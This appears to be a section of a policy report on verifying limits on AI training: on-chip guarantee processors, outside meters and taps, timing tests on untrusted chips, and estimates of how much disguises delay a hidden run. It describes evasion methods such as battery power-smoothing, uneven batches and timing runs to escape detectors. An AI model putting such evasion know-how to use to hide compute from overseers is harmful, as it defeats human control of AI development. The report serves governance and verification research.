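In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. This avoids most of the telemetry problem because the verifier doesn't need to trust the chip's own counters. The guarantee processors also encrypt the data that the chips exchange and give the keys only to approved chips, so an operator can't secretly add others to the cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links to other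 chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own, and that encrypting traffic on its slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%. Ansari notes that nobody has published the full performance loss from passing everything through such a processor.

Both sides also have to believe that the guarantee processor has no hidden functions. Because it is much simpler than an AI chip, its designers could publish the whole design, and inspectors could compare that design with scans of randomly chosen units. Another option is to put three processors from different manufacturers in each enclosure and accept any result that two of them agree on.

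The enclosure is a harder engineering problem because it has to release up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single Nvidia B200 without leaving a way in. Nobody should open it for repairs, so a large enclosure needs spare chips inside. Large enclosures are still quicker to introduce because they don't have to fit closely around one type of chip. However, an operator that defeats one gains access to everything in it.

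O'Gara and colleagues cover a wider range of built-in functions, including licenses that expire after a chip has done a set amount of work. Chips in a secret data center would then slow down or stop. An outside meter can't do this because it works only in the building where it is installed. But whoever issues the licenses could also disable a rival's chips in a dispute, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

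### Keeping trust off the chip

The other approach treats the AI chip as untrusted and relies on separate instruments, such as power meters and network taps, that the verifier supplies or has examined. Baker and colleagues argue that on-chip verification is basically weak because the same chip does the work and checks it. Better security could slow the whole chip or delay its release, and its manufacturer has strong commercial reasons to avoid both. Hardware-security academics told Baker and colleagues that manufacturers rarely invite leading outside laboratories to test their products. A rival state may not trust the manufacturer at all. A separate device can be simple and slow, and its designers can give priority to security.

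The main objection to separate instruments is that they have to infer what the chip is doing from outside it, and Baker and colleagues accept this objection. An operator can, for example, use a battery to flatten the power draw that the meter measures.

Separate instruments also contain chips, and an operator may suspect that the instruments are meant to spy on it or sabotage its work. Baker and colleagues propose that both states use the same simple, published designs. The operator could take random samples apart and physically limit how much data the rest can transmit. The verifier would still need seals and inspections to be sure that nobody had tampered with its instruments.

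The two schools overlap in practice. Petrie and Aarne describe a guarantee processor that could replace a server's network card, Baker and colleagues classify flexHEGs as a kind of network tap, and an early flexHEG prototype measures power use from outside the chip. The schools disagree more deeply over whether two rival states could ever trust the same complex device. FlexHEGs depend on that trust, while Cankaya's low-trust system has each side check the work on its own computers and compare the results.

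### How soon could either be ready?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to all the leading AI chips. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in October 2026, the whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more for widespread use. Both estimates leave open what happens to the old chips, which would remain useful for smaller forbidden runs long after frontier developers had replaced them.

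Designers of both schools therefore want equipment that they can retrofit, meaning add to existing chips.

| Approach | Works with existing chips? | When it could be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested software | Yes, if they support attestation | In limited use by 2025 | The operator can run other software |
| New firmware | Yes, if the manufacturer signs it | Sooner than new hardware | Relies on the chip's existing security |
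| Retrofitted guarantee processor | Yes | Designers' goal is 2027 | Easier to separate from the chip |
| Built-in guarantee processor | No | 3.7–7.9 years after work starts | Older chips stay in use |
| Outside meters and taps | Yes, for most versions | Under two years for some equipment | Has to infer what the chip is doing |

The 2027 date is a design goal from April 2025, not a forecast, and was chosen because developers were about to build huge data centers. The estimate for outside equipment comes from Scher and Thiergart, who gave it for devices that limit a cluster's connections. The most capable taps would take longer, because they need new hardware next to the chip.

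Ansari suggests adapting today's counters for cooperative companies under domestic rules and using sealed guarantee processors where the stakes are higher. For a treaty between rivals in the next few years, outside instruments seem like the better choice, mainly because the parties wouldn't have to wait for new chips.

### Testing a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues try to do without trustworthy hardware in the data center altogether. The verifier sends the chip a task that it can finish on time only if it isn't too busy with something else, then checks both the answer and the delay. Each task includes fresh random numbers, so the operator can't prepare answers in advance. The team designed four kinds of task:

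| Task | What it occupies | What happened when the chip had other work |
|---|---|---|
| Searching at random for a number that meets a condition | General processing units and memory | Answers took longer, especially with larger models |
| A long chain of calculations, each using the last result | General processing units | Answers took longer |
| Multiplying very large matrices | The units that do most AI arithmetic | Answers took longer, especially with larger models |
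| Hashing a large block of random data stored on the chip | The chip's fast memory | Answers took longer if a model pushed some of the data out |

The first two tests were run on a T4, an older and smaller Nvidia chip, and the other two on an H100. The memory test gave the clearest result. The H100 took more than 350 milliseconds longer to respond when a 60-gigabyte block of data was in the host computer's memory instead of its own. A language model with 72 billion weights left too little room for the whole block, which was detectable from the delay.

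The first three tasks have to run continuously, so they use extra power and slow the operator's legitimate work. The memory test runs only at random moments, about once a minute on average, and barely slows the chip. But it permanently occupies 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, which few honest operators could spare on a chip in use. It makes more sense for chips declared idle.

These experiments don't show that the method can detect training, because the competing work was always inference and the tasks measure only how busy a chip is. Monfared and colleagues set no alarm limits and report no false-alarm or detection rates. Their numerical fingerprint also identifies only the model of chip, so a correct, on-time answer could have come from a different H100 than the one the verifier meant to test.

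A chip that passes the memory test still has 20 gigabytes free. Across 10,000 chips, that adds up to 200 terabytes, while the weights, gradients and optimizer data for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 11 terabytes. The verifier would therefore have to rely on the timing tasks to detect a hidden training run spread thinly across the cluster. Nobody has measured how much hidden work a chip can do before its answers become noticeably late.

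## How long does a given penalty delay an evader?

A disguise that defeats every instrument may still slow training. In a small test, training with uneven batches, the strongest disguise against a power meter, took 93% more data to reach the same result. If the same penalty applied to a large run, one that normally takes 90 days would take about 174 days (90 × 1.93) on the same hardware.

The penalty would delay a 90-day training run by 84 days. When Kimpson and colleagues retuned the training settings, the penalty fell to 81%, which would make the delay 73 days. A much larger uncertainty is whether a penalty measured on a model with 30 million weights applies to a frontier model at all. The operator could also stop on day 90 with a weaker model, about as good as one trained openly for 47 days.

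### When penalties multiply

An operator can combine uneven batches with cover work, such as answering users on the same chips. If T₀ is the length of the open run, the disguised run takes

T = T₀ × (1 + a) × (1 + b) / s

where a is the throughput cost, b the learning cost and s the share of chip-time that goes to training. Uneven batches have almost no throughput cost, so a is zero here.

| Share of chip-time for training | Even batches | Uneven batches |
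|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 days | 174 days |
| 50% | 180 days | 347 days |
| 10% | 900 days | 1,737 days (4.8 years) |

The penalties multiply because cover work reduces the hours available for training, while uneven batches reduce what the model learns in each hour. It isn't clear that combining the two disguises would hide training better than either one alone, since Kimpson and colleagues tested each separately.

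Penalties overlap when two disguises use the same chip-time. Random pauses between training steps made training take 159% longer, so the chips sit idle for 61% of the run. If the operator fills the pauses with inference, the run still takes 233 days, though the chips would need to hold both models in memory because the pauses are too short to swap one for the other. Dividing 233 days by the 39% of chip-time left for training would give 597 days, but that would count the idle time twice. Likewise, Gargiulo and Kulp's throughput figures for decoy inference already include the time spent on the decoys.

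The combined effect of two learning penalties is harder to estimate. By Epoch AI's reading, training in eight groups that rarely synchronize carries a penalty of about a factor of 1.5. Multiplying that by 1.93 gives 2.9, or 261 days. The true figure could be lower, because uneven batches waste less data when the batches are small, and dividing the work among eight groups makes each group's batches smaller. In the earlier example with batches of 1 and 19, the waste was about a third, but if eight groups share those batches equally, the same formula gives about 9% within each group. The true figure could also be higher, because the two kinds of error might make each other worse. Nobody has tested this combination. Rahman multiplies the efficiency factors in the small-site simulator, which is a reasonable first estimate.

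Some disguises cost money but don't delay the run, such as a battery that smooths the power draw. An operator that can buy 93% more chips can also finish a run with uneven batches in roughly the original 90 days. For the cluster of 10,000 H100s, the extra chips would cost about $280 million. The calculations in this section therefore apply best to an operator that can't get more chips, perhaps because of export controls or a registry.

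### Measuring the delay against better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a penalty factor p cancels out this many years of progress:

delay in years = ln(p) / ln(g)

A threefold gain per year would offset a factor of 1.93 in ln(1.93) / ln(3) = 0.6 years, or about seven months. An operator with a fixed cluster and only 90 days to train would have to wait that long before a disguised run could match an open run started today.

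Estimates of g vary widely. Scher and Thiergart use about 3, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than those of earlier work but broadly consistent with them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That estimate is only an indirect guide to training, because it is based on the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for better hardware.

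| Yearly efficiency gain | Delay from uneven batches (factor 1.93) | Delay with 90% cover work as well (factor 19.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54× | 18 months | 6.9 years |
| 2× | 11 months | 4.3 years |
| 3× | 7 months | 2.7 years |
| 6× | 4.4 months | 1.7 years |
| 6.75× | 4.1 months | 1.6 years |

A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend on the size of the training run. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, but for a run of 10^16 FLOP the gain could have been only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. A factor of 1.93 means a delay of eight months at the first rate and more than two years at the second. The rules cover only runs far larger than 10^16 FLOP, so the faster rate is probably the better guide.

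The paper also finds that progress was very uneven. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. An operator that waits seven months for better methods might therefore gain nothing, or far more than it needs.

### Should the evader start now or wait?

For a small penalty, running longer is better than waiting. The disguised run of 174 days finishes 84 days late, whereas waiting for better algorithms takes seven months. For a large penalty, the operator can do better by waiting first. If it waits t years, the run shrinks to T/gᵗ, so the model is ready after

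t + T/gᵗ

years. This total is smallest when the run itself lasts 1/ln(g) years, which is about 11 months at a threefold yearly gain. A run that would take longer than that today is worth postponing.

Instead of starting the 4.8-year run from the first table immediately, the operator could wait 18 months, train for 11 months with better methods, and finish in 29 months, about half the time. This assumes that it can use the new methods, which other developers may keep secret, and that it can't adopt them partway through a run. There would also be no training to detect during the wait.

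A frontier company has less time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combining this with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms gives 15-fold growth, so the longest worthwhile run is 1/ln(15) years, or 4.4 months. This is close to Rahman's figure of four and a half months for today's pace. An open run of 90 days fits within that limit, but a disguised run of 174 days exceeds it, so a competitor could start later and finish with a better model.

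### Exposure to detection

A longer run also gives inspectors more time to detect it. If each weekly check has a 10% chance of detecting the run, as in the earlier example, the overall chance of detection rises from 75% over 13 weeks to 93% over the 25 weeks that the run with uneven batches would take.

With random checks of individual chips, the chance of detection depends on the total chip-hours. Spreading the same chip-hours over a longer run barely changes that chance, so cover work doesn't increase this kind of exposure. A disguise that makes the model learn less per chip-hour does increase it, because the run then needs more chip-hours. With 93% more chip-hours, a 95% chance of detection rises to 99.7%. Staff who might talk have more time to do so in any longer run, including one lengthened only by cover work.

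Extra time helps little if the detector can't recognize the disguise, which happened in about one in eight of the simulated runs with the strongest form of uneven batches. Kimpson and colleagues found that escape depended partly on the rhythm of the run. An operator that knew the detector could choose a favorable rhythm in advance and might escape much more often.

### Cost against the chance of being caught

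Let V be the value of the finished model to the operator, K the cost of the run, q the chance that the verifier catches it before it finishes, and F the loss from getting caught. If the operator has to spend K either way and gets no model when caught, cheating pays when

(1 − q)V > K + qF

Suppose, for illustration, that the model is worth $2 billion, the run costs $100 million, and getting caught means losing the model and another $500 million. With a 75% chance of detection, the operator expects to gain $25 million. A 93% learning cost raises the cost of the run to $193 million and the chance of detection to 93%, so the operator expects to lose $518 million. Of that $543 million drop, $93 million is extra computing and $450 million comes from the extra 12 weeks of exposure. A penalty therefore deters far more when the verifier has some independent chance of catching the run each week.

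If a government values the same model at $20 billion, it still expects to gain about $740 million from the disguised run. The verifier would have to raise the government's loss from getting caught above about $1.3 billion to deter it.

*The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the decision to join an agreement from the decision to obey it. In its model, larger fines deter cheating but may discourage developers from joining, while better detection deters cheating without that effect. Reducing false sanctions encourages developers both to join and to obey. For example, a compliant developer with a 2% chance of a mistaken $500 million sanction expects to lose $10 million by taking part. With a $2 billion sanction, the expected loss rises to $40 million.

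The value of the model and the cost of the run also change over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes a RAND framework in which actors weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. As hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, the cost falls and more actors have a reason to acquire the capability. The gap between the number who want it and the number a regime will tolerate keeps widening. A fixed penalty factor postpones the date at which each actor can afford the capability, but doesn't stop the cost from falling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, the total gain is 3.9-fold a year, so a penalty factor of 1.93 postpones the date by less than six months.

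### Does a large penalty make cheating pointless?

Kimpson and colleagues conclude that a modest meter makes hidden training "both detectable and expensive", and Rahman and Tajdari expect some disguises to be too expensive for the largest runs. This is a good argument about frontier companies. They compete on speed, and can lose much of the benefit of a new model if it is delayed by three months. They also have little to gain from evading rules like Europe's or California's, which require them to report and manage risks but not to stop training.

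Rahman reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about small sites and doesn't consider the roughly threefold cost of training there a substantial barrier. The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about who is cheating and how fast everyone else's AI is progressing. Rahman assumes a treaty has slowed AI progress, so the evader can take up to two years. A 90-day run could take eight times as long and still fit within that time. With uneven batches, the operator could give three-quarters of its chip-time to cover work and still finish.

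A treaty that slows AI progress makes delay less of a deterrent, because the evader only has to beat developers who obey the limit rather than fast-moving competitors. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP, as in the draft treaty, and an operator secretly uses 10^25. With a penalty of 1.93, its model is as good as one from an open run of 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the legal maximum. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed threefold each year, compliant developers would take 18 months to catch up. A state that wants a military advantage might consider that lead well worth a few months' delay. An actor that wants a model for a particular attack may not care about competitors and can wait until the model is ready.

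Against such actors, verification has to rely mostly on the chance of detection. MIRI argues that its proposed methods together make it "highly unlikely" that a network of small sites would stay secret. These methods include inspections that the United States or China could demand at a suspected site. MIRI may be right about a network of thousands of sites, but it gives no detection rate, and the cheapest run above the treaty's limit would need only two sites.

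A delay that deters no one can still be useful if governments use the time. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer guesses that strict checks on inference would slow training for at least a year, because developers would need about that long to invent ways around them. If governments had already spent a year preparing, they would have two years in total to develop verification, which might be enough to build better security into the chips. Clymer expects this approach to fail if AI systems are already speeding up research on algorithms. For example, if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the penalty of 1.93 would delay an evader by only about three and a half months.

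Delay offers the least protection under rules on modifying existing models. The cluster of 10,000 H100s can reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training in about seven hours. A 93% penalty would raise that to 14 hours. Even if the operator also used 99% of its chip-time for cover work, it would finish in eight weeks.
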